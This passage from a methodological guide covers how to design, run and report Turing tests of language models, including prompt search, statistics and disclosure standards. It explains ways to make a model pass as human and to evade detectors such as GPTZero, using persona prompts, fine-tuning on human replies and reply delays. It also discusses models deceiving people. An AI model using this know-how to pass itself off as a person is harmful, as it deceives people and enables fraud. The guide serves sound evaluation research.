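People and the classifier also disagreed about BlenderBot, which was the hardest model for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attend to the whole conversation, while the classifier uses the statistics of single sentences. A bot that asks friendly, relevant questions might seem human to a reader even if it writes sentences that no person would.

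These judges all read finished texts, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test, in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo for up to 20 exchanges. The interrogators were right every time, although readers of finished conversations had found GPT-3.5 fairly hard to detect. Choosing the topics may have helped the interrogators, because they could ask about family, obscure science or anything the model might refuse to discuss. Reply times may also have helped, because the model's delays only roughly matched human typing.

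The model's preparation mattered here as well. In a follow-up with 28 people, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, and interrogators were no longer always right, though they did better in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 itself passed half of its live two-party games when Jones and Bergen gave it the Dragon prompt. So a live interrogator can find faults that no transcript shows, but a team can fix many of them.

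### Optimising against an automatic judge

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, scores each with an automatic judge and keeps the best. Each score is the prompt's true quality plus an error. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of σ_Q and the errors one of σ_E, and both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is on average

σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

If both standard deviations are 5 points, the winning prompt will look about 13 points better than average but will actually be about 7 points better.

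Scoring more transcripts reduces random error but not the judge's consistent biases, and a long search will find whatever those biases reward. For example, a team that used GPT-4 to pick the more human of two answers would gradually select longer answers, which people already associate with machines.

GPTZero was worse at detecting ELIZA than at detecting any of the other five machines in Inverse Turing Bench, so by that measure ELIZA is the most humanlike of the six. But human interrogators picked ELIZA as the human only about a third as often as they picked GPT-4.5 with a persona. A team that optimised a witness only against GPTZero could end up with one that writes unlike any modern chatbot and also unlike any person.

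The problem gets worse if the team reports the same judge's score as its result. If it trains a witness until GPTZero is right half the time, it has shown only that the witness evades GPTZero. Detection software rarely flagged the passages from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but a classifier trained on those models' writing might have caught many more.

Pagan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using one classifier to choose among the 20 replies and another to measure the result. They also found that removing one cue can leave others in place. After they improved the prompts, hashtags and emojis became much weaker cues on X, and average word length became the strongest cue on all three platforms.

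Hager and colleagues chose not to publish a detailed list of the cues behind their judges' errors, since developers could use it to tune their systems. They also warn that training on the 557 games would make the benchmark less useful. A small classifier trained on some of the games was right 78 per cent of the time on the rest.

### What an automatic judge can screen

Software is good at finding obvious faults in large numbers of transcripts. A language model can check whether a witness has admitted to being an AI, contradicted its own biography or answered a casual question with a paragraph. It can do this after every revision, so the team doesn't have to test versions with human judges when they were bound to fail.

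An automated judge can also rank versions roughly, but the most accurate judge isn't necessarily the best one for this. GPTZero had the highest accuracy in Inverse Turing Bench, but the persona prompt hardly affected its results, even though it made witnesses much harder for people to detect. The prompt also made witnesses much harder for Opus and GPT-5.5 to detect, so these less accurate judges would have been more useful to a team choosing between prompts.

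Before a team relies on a software judge, it can run the judge on old games and see whether the versions that fooled people most often also fooled the software. Hager and colleagues' results support such agreement only for the large difference between having a persona and not having one. Nobody has shown that a language model can reliably tell which of two good personas people will find more convincing.

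The final result has to come from new human interrogators, because they can ask their own questions and the test is about whom they take for human. In the games with a persona prompt, interrogators picked the machine as the human 60 per cent of the time, so the machines passed. If Opus had judged those games, the machines would have won 41 per cent of them and failed.

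## How to search for the best version and still test it fairly

A team that tries many versions of a witness and picks the highest scorer will usually pick one whose score was partly luck, so that score will be too high. Playing two separate sets of games solves this problem. In development games, people talk to versions the team is still comparing and improving. In confirmatory games, new interrogators talk to a system the team can no longer change, and only these games count towards the result.

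### A procedure for a small team

Suppose three people have four weeks, 2,000 development games and money for nearly as many confirmatory ones. They could work like this:

1. Write down the effort budget and the stopping rule. The simplest rule is to stop when the development games run out. Stopping when the score levels off sounds more sensible, but a score from 50 games can easily be 10 points too high or too low.

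2. Write 20 prompts that differ in more than wording. Some can describe characters of different ages and moods, one can give style rules without a character, and one can come from the model itself. Software can first find the prompts under which the model admits to being an AI, so that the team can repair them. Then play 30 games with each prompt, 600 in total.

3. Read the transcripts and the interrogators' reasons, and revise the most promising prompts. Four rounds with four versions each, at 50 games per version, take another 800 games.

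4. Fine-tune the model. At about four messages a game, the 1,400 games so far contain some 5,600 replies from human witnesses, which the team can use if those people agreed to it.

5. Play the last 600 development games with six finalists, three that rely on a prompt alone and three fine-tuned versions. Choose the best of each kind.

6. Freeze the system. This includes a dated version of the model, the prompt, the fine-tuned weights, the temperature and the reply delay. The news and the local time have to stay current, so the team freezes the rule for updating them.

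7. Preregister the hypotheses, the number of games, the grounds for excluding a game, the analysis and the standard for passing.

8. Recruit people who haven't played before, assign them to systems at random, and play the planned number of games. If a software fault forces a change to the system, start the count again.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a similar division for researchers who use a model to label texts. They explore freely on 10 to 20 per cent of their hand-labelled examples, compare a fixed set of prompts on 40 to 60 per cent, and test the best one on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. They may not edit the prompts after seeing the results of the comparison.

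The rule against late edits also applies to a Turing test, but the percentages don't. Researchers can run every prompt on the same labelled texts, but they can't replay a game with a different witness, so each extra prompt needs its own games. The confirmatory games also need a larger share, because each one gives only a single win or loss.

### How luck picks the winner

Suppose all 20 prompts have a true win rate of 40 per cent, and the team plays 50 games with each. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about

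40 + 1.87 × 6.9 = 53 per cent.

If the team then plays new games with the winning prompt, the prompt's score will fall back to about 40 per cent. The prompt is as good as it was before, but it won because of a lucky set of games, and it's no more likely than any other prompt to have another.

The table gives the best score that a team should expect when every prompt really wins 40 per cent of its games.

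| Prompts tried | 50 games each | 200 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 44% |
| 20 | 53% | 46% |
| 100 | 57% | 49% |

A bigger search is more likely to find a good prompt, but it also makes the problem worse. If the prompts' true win rates average 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 20 prompts, each tested in 50 games, will score about 63 per cent but have a true win rate of about 55. The search has found a much better prompt than average, but the team needs new games to learn how good it is.

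Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias on tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and kept each rewrite that scored higher on a fixed set of test items. After 11 to 20 rounds, they compared the improvement on the fixed set with the improvement on 600 items that had not been used to choose rewrites. The improvement on the fixed set was too large by 13.6 percentage points when the set had 16 items, 7.2 points when it had 64 and 1.7 points when it had 256.

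The amount of data also affects whether the chosen prompt is even better than an ordinary one. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), researchers picked the best prompt on 1,500 documents and tested it on 1,500 others. Across 1,000 random splits, the chosen prompt beat the basic one every time. With very small sets of examples, however, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports about a 27 per cent chance that choosing a prompt lowers accuracy by roughly 13 per cent compared with an average prompt.

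Thirty games per prompt is closer to the case with little data. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the team can safely drop a prompt that wins 2 games out of 30 but can't rank two that win 11 and 13. When the number of games is limited, it makes sense to give promising prompts more of them, as Jones and Bergen's public site did.

Confirmatory games correct the winner's score, but they don't show what another team would get from a search of the same size. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measure the whole procedure of searching with a given budget and then using the result. In their experiments with exam questions, the winner's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value.

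That gap probably exaggerates the effect of luck, because part of it is the real advantage of the best prompt over the others. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40 per cent gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30. The distinction is still useful, because one search may succeed while another on the same budget fails. Several teams would have to run the whole search independently to measure that variation.

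### Checking that a revision helped

A revised prompt can easily be worse than the original. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. People who have read the transcripts may do better than a small model editing its own instructions, but Jones and Bergen found that even small edits to their prompts had unexpected effects. They made their most successful prompt, Dragon, by lightly editing another, Sierra, to make the witness less informal. Dragon's pass rate was 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Sierra, but similar edits to other prompts didn't help.

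With 50 games for each version, the standard error of the difference in win rate is about 10 percentage points. A revision that really lowers the win rate by 10 points will therefore look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases it will look about 5 points better on average. A team that accepts every apparent improvement will sometimes replace a prompt with a worse one.

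The team should also play new games with the current best prompt in every round, instead of comparing each revision with that prompt's old score. The prompt was chosen because it scored highest in the previous round, so its old score is probably inflated, and a slightly better revision may look worse. Hu and Tang suspect that something like this happened in their experiments. But drawing new test items every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, so the benefit may be modest.

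It helps to change one thing at a time in at least some comparisons. Jones and Bergen tested a version of Dragon that asked for few spelling and grammar errors instead of some, and its pass rate was 35 per cent in 57 games. This suggests that the errors helped Dragon pass as human.

### Four systems to compare

To separate the effects of prompting and fine-tuning, the confirmatory games should include all four combinations of weights and prompt. The win rates in this table are made up to show how to read the results:

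| | Minimal prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 36% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 55% | 65% |

In this example, the best prompt raises the original model's win rate by 24 points but the fine-tuned model's by only 10. Fine-tuning adds 19 points without the prompt and 5 with it. The two methods mostly fix the same faults, so adding their separate gains would predict a win rate of 79 per cent, when the combination achieves 65.

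The comparison works only if both systems in each row have the same weights and both systems in each column have the same prompt. If the fine-tuned model does better with a different prompt, the model with that prompt is a fifth system.

With 380 games for each system, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 points for a win rate, 7 points for a gain and 10 points for the difference between two gains. In the example, the prompt's gain is 14 points smaller after fine-tuning, so the team could be fairly confident that the gains from prompting and fine-tuning overlap.

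The team should also name in advance the one system it expects to pass. If it tests four systems that all fall just short of the standard, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 19 per cent. The test should include ELIZA too, as a check on the interrogators.

### Why "not significantly below 50 per cent" is a poor standard

In their three-party study, Jones and Bergen counted a witness as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, about 31 to 53 per cent, includes 50, so they describe this witness as indistinguishable from humans in that population. But the interval also includes 35 per cent, a win rate at which interrogators would be right 65 per cent of the time.

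As in the Finnish study, this standard is easier to pass with fewer games. A machine that wins only 2 games out of 10 passes, because its score is not significantly below 50 per cent in a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level. Random guessing would give a result that low 5.5 per cent of the time. A machine that wins 470 games out of 1,000 is significantly below 50 per cent and fails, although it is much more likely than the first to be close to human.

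This mistake is common in other fields. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s found that 67 per cent had claimed two treatments were equivalent after a test merely failed to find a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a test may find no difference because there is none that matters, or because the study is too small or noisy to detect one.

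Jones and Bergen knew about the problem, so they used ELIZA as a check, halved the *p* values to make the test stricter for the machines, and tested whether any witness was significantly *above* 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt met this much harder standard in both populations, so its success doesn't depend on the weaker standard.

### Choosing a margin

A better approach is to decide beforehand how far below 50 per cent a win rate can be before the difference matters. With a margin of 5 points, the machine passes only if the data rule out a win rate of 45 per cent or less. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. In practice, the team calculates a 90 per cent interval and checks that its lower end is above 45. (The interval is 90 per cent because a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level ignores the 5 per cent at the other end.)

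An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so the whole interval must lie between 45 and 55 per cent. It is usually called "two one-sided tests" because it separately rules out rates that are too low and rates that are too high.

A team that wants to know whether a machine can impersonate people should use a non-inferiority test, and one that wants to claim the two are indistinguishable needs an equivalence test. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona prompt, so it easily passes a non-inferiority test but fails an equivalence test. Interrogators took it for the human at least as often as they took real people, but something in the conversations did distinguish it from them, since reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time.

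Some of Jones and Bergen's results look different under a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin:

| Witness and interrogators | Wins | 90% interval | Not significantly below 50% | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, Prolific | 111 of 147 | 70–81% | Passes | Passes |
| Llama, persona, undergraduates | 49 of 108 | 37–53% | Passes | Undecided |
| Llama, minimal, Prolific | 33 of 70 | 37–57% | Passes | Undecided |
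| GPT-4.5, minimal, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 33–51% | Passes | Undecided |
| GPT-4.5, minimal, undergraduates | 18 of 65 | 19–37% | Fails | Fails |

"Undecided" is a legitimate result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists it as one of four possible outcomes of combining an equivalence test with an ordinary one. Here it means that the true win rate could be above or below 45 per cent, and that only more games can settle which.

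No formula gives the right margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend identifying the smallest difference that would change a theory or a decision, then stating the margin prominently and defending it. *Superiority and non-inferiority* says that the smallest difference that matters shouldn't depend on which of the two kinds of test a researcher runs. In a three-party test, a 5-point margin allows interrogators to be right up to 55 per cent of the time, and a 10-point margin up to 60 per cent. Someone who worries about online fraud might accept 10 points, since a person who is right 60 per cent of the time will still fall for many impostors.

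When nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to detect. This is practical, but it would let a team with 50 games choose a very wide margin and then announce a pass. A team that chooses its margin this way should say that its result rules out a large difference and avoid the word "indistinguishable".

An equivalence test still needs ELIZA as a control, because any machine would pass it if enough bored interrogators chose at random. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the same danger in medicine, where a trial may lack the sensitivity to detect a real difference. The preregistration can require ELIZA's interval to lie entirely below 40 per cent before any pass counts.

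### How many games

To estimate a win rate near 50 per cent to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, a team needs

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 independent games.

A sample of 384 games is enough to describe a system's performance but often too small to show that it passes with a 5-point margin. If the true win rate is exactly 50 per cent, as it would be for a perfect imitator, the system has only a 62 per cent chance of passing the non-inferiority test and a 25 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test.

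For a given chance of success, called the power, the number of games for a non-inferiority test is about

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + *z*)² / (*p* − *L*)²,

where *p* is the expected win rate and *L* is the lowest acceptable one. For 80 per cent power, *z* is 0.84. With an expected rate of 50 per cent and a limit of 45, the team needs about 620 games. An equivalence test with the same margin needs about 860. Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts both numbers to a quarter.

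A machine that does better than people needs fewer games to show non-inferiority. If the team expects a win rate of 55 per cent, about 155 games are enough. The team shouldn't base this expectation on the winning version's development score, because that score is inflated.

The two-party test needs more places for participants than the three-party test for this purpose, because the team has to estimate the human pass rate as well as the machine's. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for comparing two such rates. With a true pass rate of 66 per cent for both, a 5-point margin and 80 per cent power, the team needs about 1,110 games with the machine and 1,110 with human witnesses. A game with the machine takes one person and a game with a human witness takes two, so these games need 3,330 places, compared with 1,240 for 620 three-party games.

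### Several verdicts from one interrogator

All these numbers assume independent games. Four verdicts from one person contain less information than verdicts from four people, because a skilled interrogator will tend to be right every time and a careless one will often be wrong. The standard correction multiplies the number of games by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where *k* is the number of games that each interrogator plays with the system, and ρ measures how alike one person's verdicts are. If interrogators' individual chances of being fooled have a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 50 per cent, ρ is 0.15²/0.25, or 0.09.

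With four games per interrogator, the team would need 27 per cent more games, or 488 instead of 384. If ten interrogators played 40 games each, the correction factor would be 4.5, so the 400 games would be worth only about 89 independent ones, and the study would mostly measure how good those ten people are.

The simplest solution is for each interrogator to play only one game with each system. Jones and Bergen did this in their five-minute study, so ρ hardly affects each system's win rate there. But people also took turns as human witnesses, and someone who comes across as a robot will lose to many machines, which makes the verdicts in that person's games more alike. A regression can allow for both effects by giving each interrogator and each human witness their own adjustment. Jones and Bergen included an adjustment for each interrogator when they compared the persona prompt with the minimal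 one.

Participants in Jones and Bergen's study met the same persona twice, so the researchers preregistered a plan to drop the second game with a persona if interrogators were more accurate in it. The difference wasn't significant in either population (*p* = 0.11 for the students), so they kept all the games. By the standard Tomek and colleagues recommend, this result doesn't show that repetition had no effect. The safer plan is to randomize the order of the systems and also report results from each interrogator's first game with a persona.

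The four systems and ELIZA fit into one experiment with 620 participants. Each participant plays three games as interrogator and three as human witness, for a total of 1,860 games. Every interrogator plays one game with the main system, which is the one the team expects to pass, and one with each of two of the other four. The main system therefore gets 620 games, the three other versions get 380 each and ELIZA gets 100.

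### What it would cost

Jones and Bergen paid Prolific workers $13.75 for eight rounds, or about $1.72 a round. Each three-party game needs two people, so it costs about $3.44 before the platform's fee and the cost of running the models.

The real figure is a little higher because some people drop out and some games don't count. Jones and Bergen recruited 169 workers, excluded 11 who had taken part in a similar experiment, and removed 24 games in which the interrogator exchanged fewer than two messages with a witness, leaving 576 games. If all 169 people received the full payment, each usable game cost $4.03.

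| Part of the study | Games | At $3.44 | At $4.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2,000 | $6,900 | $8,100 |
| Confirmatory | 1,860 | $6,400 | $7,500 |
| Total | 3,860 | $13,300 | $15,600 |

A laboratory can easily afford this, and so can many university groups. A group with less money could play the development games with unpaid volunteers on a public website, as Jones and Bergen did in the exploratory study that produced their persona prompt. However, a prompt that works on volunteers may not be the best one for paid participants. The group could also drop one or two comparison systems, but it should keep enough games for the main one.

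Some of the money might go on bonuses, which Jones and Bergen's public game lacked. In a three-party test, the interrogator and the human witness succeed or fail together, so the researchers can reward both for a correct verdict. At 50 cents each, the bonuses add $1 to the cost of every game the machine loses. If the machine still wins half its games, it has done so against people who had a reason to try.

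### Ethics review, consent and debriefing

A Turing test involves deception, since the machine claims to be a person. The deception is mild if participants know they may be talking to a machine, which interrogators in a standard test have to know anyway. The team should still submit the study to an ethics board before the development games begin, because those games also involve real people. Jones and Bergen had approval from their university's review board for both the public game and the later experiments.

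Their participants read that they would be matched with humans and AI systems, and agreed that the researchers could analyse and publish anonymised transcripts. Researchers should ask separately for permission to fine-tune on the messages, since someone may be happy for researchers to read their messages but not want a model to learn from them how to pass for human. The consent form should also give a deadline for withdrawing, because removing a transcript's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the transcript.

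People type personal details into chats even when nobody asks for them. The instructions can warn against this. Before training on transcripts or publishing them, the team should also check them for names, addresses and employers. A model fine-tuned on unchecked transcripts may repeat one participant's details to another.

Participants can also be abusive to each other, and a persona that swears can offend them. Jones and Bergen filtered messages automatically and let players report abuse and leave at once. Nobody reported any during the three-party experiments. The filter should be part of the frozen set-up, because blocking a witness's rude replies may make the witness seem slow or evasive.

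Debriefing has to wait until the participant has finished all their games, because feedback after each game would train interrogators for the next one. Jones and Bergen told participants at the end who or what each witness had been and what the interrogator had decided. Some people will learn that strangers took them for a machine, so the debriefing should mention how often this happens. When the other witness was GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, interrogators took almost three out of four human witnesses for the machine.

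## What a report of a Turing test should state

Most people who hear about a Turing test only read a sentence such as "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test", which leaves out the prompt, the interrogators and the search for a good version. Readers can judge the claim only if the report includes these details, and the sentence that states the result has to include the most important of them.

### Three results and how to word them

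Suppose a team has tested one prompt and the machine has lost. It could write:

> Llama-3.1-405B with the minimal prompt won 47 of 123 five-minute games (38 per cent, 95 per cent interval 30 to 47), significantly fewer than half.

These numbers come from Jones and Bergen's three-party study. If the sentence left out the prompt, it would read "Llama fails the Turing test". The same study contradicts that, because Llama won 56 per cent of its games when prompted to adopt a persona.

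A team that has searched for a good version and passed could write:

> The best of 35 versions, chosen in 2,000 development games, won 322 of 620 games with new interrogators (52 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 49 to 55 per cent). This met the preregistered standard of more than 45 per cent.

The numbers are made up, but they fit the four-week plan in the previous section, with 20 first prompts, 12 revisions and 3 fine-tuned versions, or 35 in total. The word "new" means that the score doesn't come from the games used to pick the winner. Readers can tell from the number 35 that someone who writes a single prompt will probably do worse.

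If the search fails, the team could write:

> Three people worked for four weeks, using prompting, fine-tuning and 2,000 development games. None of the versions they built passed. The best one won 236 of 620 new games (38 per cent).

The report should also state how many versions reached the final test, since the team drops most versions on little evidence. A prompt that would win half its games in the long run has a 5 per cent chance of winning 10 or fewer of its first 30, and the team might then drop it.

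None of these sentences says that the model can't pass, because that would also be a claim about preparations nobody has tried.

### Rewriting a press ranking

BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* lists the scores from Jones and Bergen's study as 73 per cent for GPT-4.5, 56 for Llama, 23 for ELIZA and 21 for GPT-4o. It describes the last two models as "much less successful".

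The numbers are right, but readers will take the list for a ranking of models. GPT-4.5 and Llama had the persona prompt, GPT-4o had only the minimal one, and ELIZA is a hand-written program that can't follow a prompt. The article mentions further down that the best results came with a persona, but it doesn't mention that GPT-4o never had one.

The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* misreports the prompts. It repeats a statement from The Independent that each system was instructed to adopt a persona, which is wrong about GPT-4o. It also attributes the lower scores of GPT-4.5 and Llama to games in which the models "were not prompted", although they had the minimal prompt. The mistake about GPT-4o may well come from UC San Diego's announcement, which also counts ELIZA as one of four large language models.

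A fair version is only slightly longer:

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent when instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old. Llama won 38 per cent, GPT-4.5 36 per cent and GPT-4o 21 per cent when given the goal, the rules and recent news but no character. The researchers did not test GPT-4o with the character. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

Readers can now see that GPT-4.5 also did badly without the character, so they have less reason to take GPT-4o's score as a sign of a much weaker model. A headline has room for only one claim, such as "AI passes five-minute Turing test when told what character to play".

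### What to disclose

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the games | Developers update models under the same name and later retire them. |
| Every prompt in full, with any text the software adds during a game | The same GPT-4 scored 6 per cent with one prompt and 50 with another. |
| Sampling settings and reply delay | One prompt scored 20 points more at one temperature than at another, and an instant reply can give a machine away. |
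| Training data and method | Fine-tuning can bring out an old skill or teach a new one. |
| Number of versions tried, and how the team chose | This shows how hard it was to find a version that passes. |
| Development games and staff time | Readers can judge whether others could repeat a success, and whether a failure followed a serious attempt. |
| Who the interrogators and human witnesses were | Students were harder to fool than Prolific workers. |
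| Pay and bonuses | People with nothing to gain may guess, or pretend to be bots for fun. |
| Time limit, actual duration and who could end a game | Longer games leave room for more questions. |
| Exclusions, with a number and a reason for each | Leaving out very short games could remove those in which the interrogator caught the machine at once. |
| Baselines | ELIZA shows whether interrogators paid attention, and a two-party pass rate means little without the human one. |
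| Results for every arm, meaning every system in the final test | A team that tests four systems and reports only the best hides three results. |
| Counts and intervals | 7 wins in 10 games and 700 in 1,000 are both 70 per cent. |
| Transcripts | Other people can look for faults that the scores don't show. |

Most of this information fits in an appendix. The hard part is keeping records during the search, because a team can't count failed prompts it has deleted.

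### Reporting standards for other AI tests

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities have been writing similar lists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. It sets a minimum for each item and a stricter requirement for full credit. At minimum, a report states how the evaluators prompted the model and sampled its answers, and whether they used tools or fine-tuning. For full credit, it also describes the training data, how they designed the prompts, the limits on time or length, and sampling parameters such as temperature. The evaluators must report any results from other test conditions or say that they tried none.

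McCaslin and colleagues don't formally require a report to state the staff time spent on elicitation, but their example text gives it as six full-time researchers over eight weeks, plus outside specialists. The researchers' time alone is 48 person-weeks, four times what three people work in four weeks. Readers learn more from a figure like this than from a phrase like "extensive prompt engineering".

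They also want evaluators to describe how they got the people in a human baseline to perform well. In a Turing test, this means publishing the instructions given to the human witnesses. A witness who has had some coaching and will get a bonus for winning is harder for the model to beat than one who was only asked to chat.

The most official of these documents is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies to developers of models that could pose risks on a large scale. Those who sign it commit to:

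- elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation, for example through prompt engineering and fine-tuning
- elicitation that at least matches what people who might misuse the model could do, and the way others are expected to use it
- enough time and staff for the evaluators, with at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations
- a report to the EU's AI Office that describes how they elicited the model, compares scores with human baselines where these apply, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

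One of the four risks that the code singles out is harmful manipulation, particularly in conversations where people can't reasonably detect it. A developer might well use a Turing test as evidence about this risk. A minimal prompt would then not be enough, because a fraudster can copy the persona prompt that Jones and Bergen published. Five transcripts would also be too few to reveal an occasional fault. If the machine identifies itself as an AI in one game out of 20, a random sample of five transcripts will include no such game 77 per cent of the time.

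Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation requirement with what eight companies report. The practices it lists include flexible limits on how much text a model may process or produce in tests of hacking skills.

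The most detailed advice on record-keeping is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. It recommends that evaluators record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how the results changed. They should also record the settings they discarded and name the company that ran the model, since the same model can perform differently with different providers.

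The network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that whether prompting should be the same depends on the question being studied. Someone who wants to know what a model is capable of may need a different prompt for each one, because a badly suited prompt "tells you little about what that model could do". A fair ranking in a Turing test could therefore give every model the same prompt, or give each the best prompt found with equal search effort, but the press rankings did neither.

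These standards are new and don't fit Turing tests exactly. The network's advice covers only evaluations that software scores, so it excludes games with live interrogators. It builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

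Full disclosure can also help people who would misuse the model. For safety tests in biology, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that even a high-level account of how evaluators enhanced a model should go only to trusted networks, and that training data should stay private. A prompt that makes a model pass as human is far less dangerous than instructions for a weapon, but a fine-tuned model that passes easily might be worth withholding. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an independent body sees the sensitive details and publishes a statement about them. The team could then keep the weights private and still publish the number of versions, the development games and the results.

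### Two published studies against the list

The table applies part of the list to a study in which a machine passed and one in which it failed.

| Item | Jones and Bergen, five-minute three-party study | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One persona prompt and one minimal prompt | One short persona prompt |
| Reply delay | Published formula | Not described |
| Versions tried | Five prompts and seven models | Several chatbots, with no comparison of prompts described |
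| Staff time | Not given | Not given |
| Interrogators | 126 students and 158 Prolific workers | People at one New Zealand university |
| Duration | Up to five minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Comparisons | ELIZA, and two models with both prompts | Man-woman games |

Jones and Bergen disclose most of what a reader needs, including the transcripts. They mainly leave out how much work went into the persona prompt. The figure of five prompts covers only the exploratory study and omits about two years of learning from public games. A paragraph on that work, with a rough number of hours, would fill the gap. A note beside GPT-4o's score that it had no persona might also have prevented some of the mistakes in the press.

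The gaps in Temtsin and colleagues' report matter more because their machine failed. The report doesn't give the reply delay, so readers can't tell whether interrogators caught GPT-4-Turbo by its writing or its speed. It also doesn't mention any other prompts, so readers have to assume that this was the first one the team tried. The lack of ELIZA does little harm here, because interrogators who identify the machine in 36 of 37 games are clearly paying attention. The study supports a claim like the first model sentence: GPT-4-Turbo, with one short, formal persona prompt, won 1 of 37 games without a time limit.

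### Does the prompt deserve the credit?

When a machine passes with a persona prompt, critics often say that the prompt supplied the skill, or that the machine passed through stylistic tricks. BGR suggests that success may depend on steering a model towards one way of talking rather than on general intelligence or adaptability. Jones and Bergen call the division between the model and its prompter "a distinction without a difference".

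With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama, which suggests that the prompt doesn't supply all the skill. But the adapted Dragon prompt worked about equally well for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though in a smaller experiment. A prompt also contains none of the conversation, so the model has to write every reply itself. When a student asks where to eat on campus, its answer has to fit the character, the place and everything it has already written.

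The prompt does supply knowledge of what gives machines away, which Jones and Bergen had collected from thousands of games. Bergen seems to accept this when he says in UC San Diego's announcement that models may be less able to work out what it takes to appear human. His remark addresses a different question from the paper's, so it isn't the retreat from the paper's position that it sounds like. He is talking about whether the model could have planned its own performance, while the paper is about whether a prompted machine that passes has really passed.

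Which question matters depends on the concern. A fraudster can copy a prompt, so it makes no difference to the victim whether the model could have written it. The second question matters more to someone who worries about models deceiving people without human help. GPT-4.5 won more than a third of its games with the minimal prompt, and interrogators in the Finnish study did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2 with a prompt that it had mostly written itself. The Week therefore goes too far in concluding that AI can't yet be "deceptive on its own".

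Reporting the scores for both prompts lets readers answer whichever question they care about. The minimal prompt tests what a model does when it knows the goal but has to find its own method, and the persona prompt tests what it can do with expert advice. The difference between the two scores can't be credited to the prompt alone, because it also depends on how well the model can use the advice. The same persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, from 36 to 73, but raised Llama's by only 18.

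The objection about style is partly an objection to the test. Bergen says that human-like mistakes aren't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A team could still measure how much style contributes by adding an arm with rules for length, slang and punctuation but no character. If that arm won as often as the full persona, the critics would be right that style was enough to pass.

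If a fine-tuned model passes with the minimal prompt, nobody could say that the prompt supplied the skill, but critics could reasonably say that the training data did. The result would also no longer show whether the model can work out for itself how to appear human, because fine-tuning would have taught it how.

Every language model learns to write from people, but a model fine-tuned for a Turing test also learns from extra data that somebody chose to help it pass. The report should therefore state how much extra data there was and whether it included transcripts of Turing tests. It should also give the original model's score with the same prompt and, ideally, the score of a much weaker model after the same training. If the weaker model passes too, the extra data probably explains most of the result. The report should also name the system in full, for example "Llama-3.1-405B fine-tuned on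 4,000 replies from human witnesses", because people who download the original Llama won't get the system that passed.
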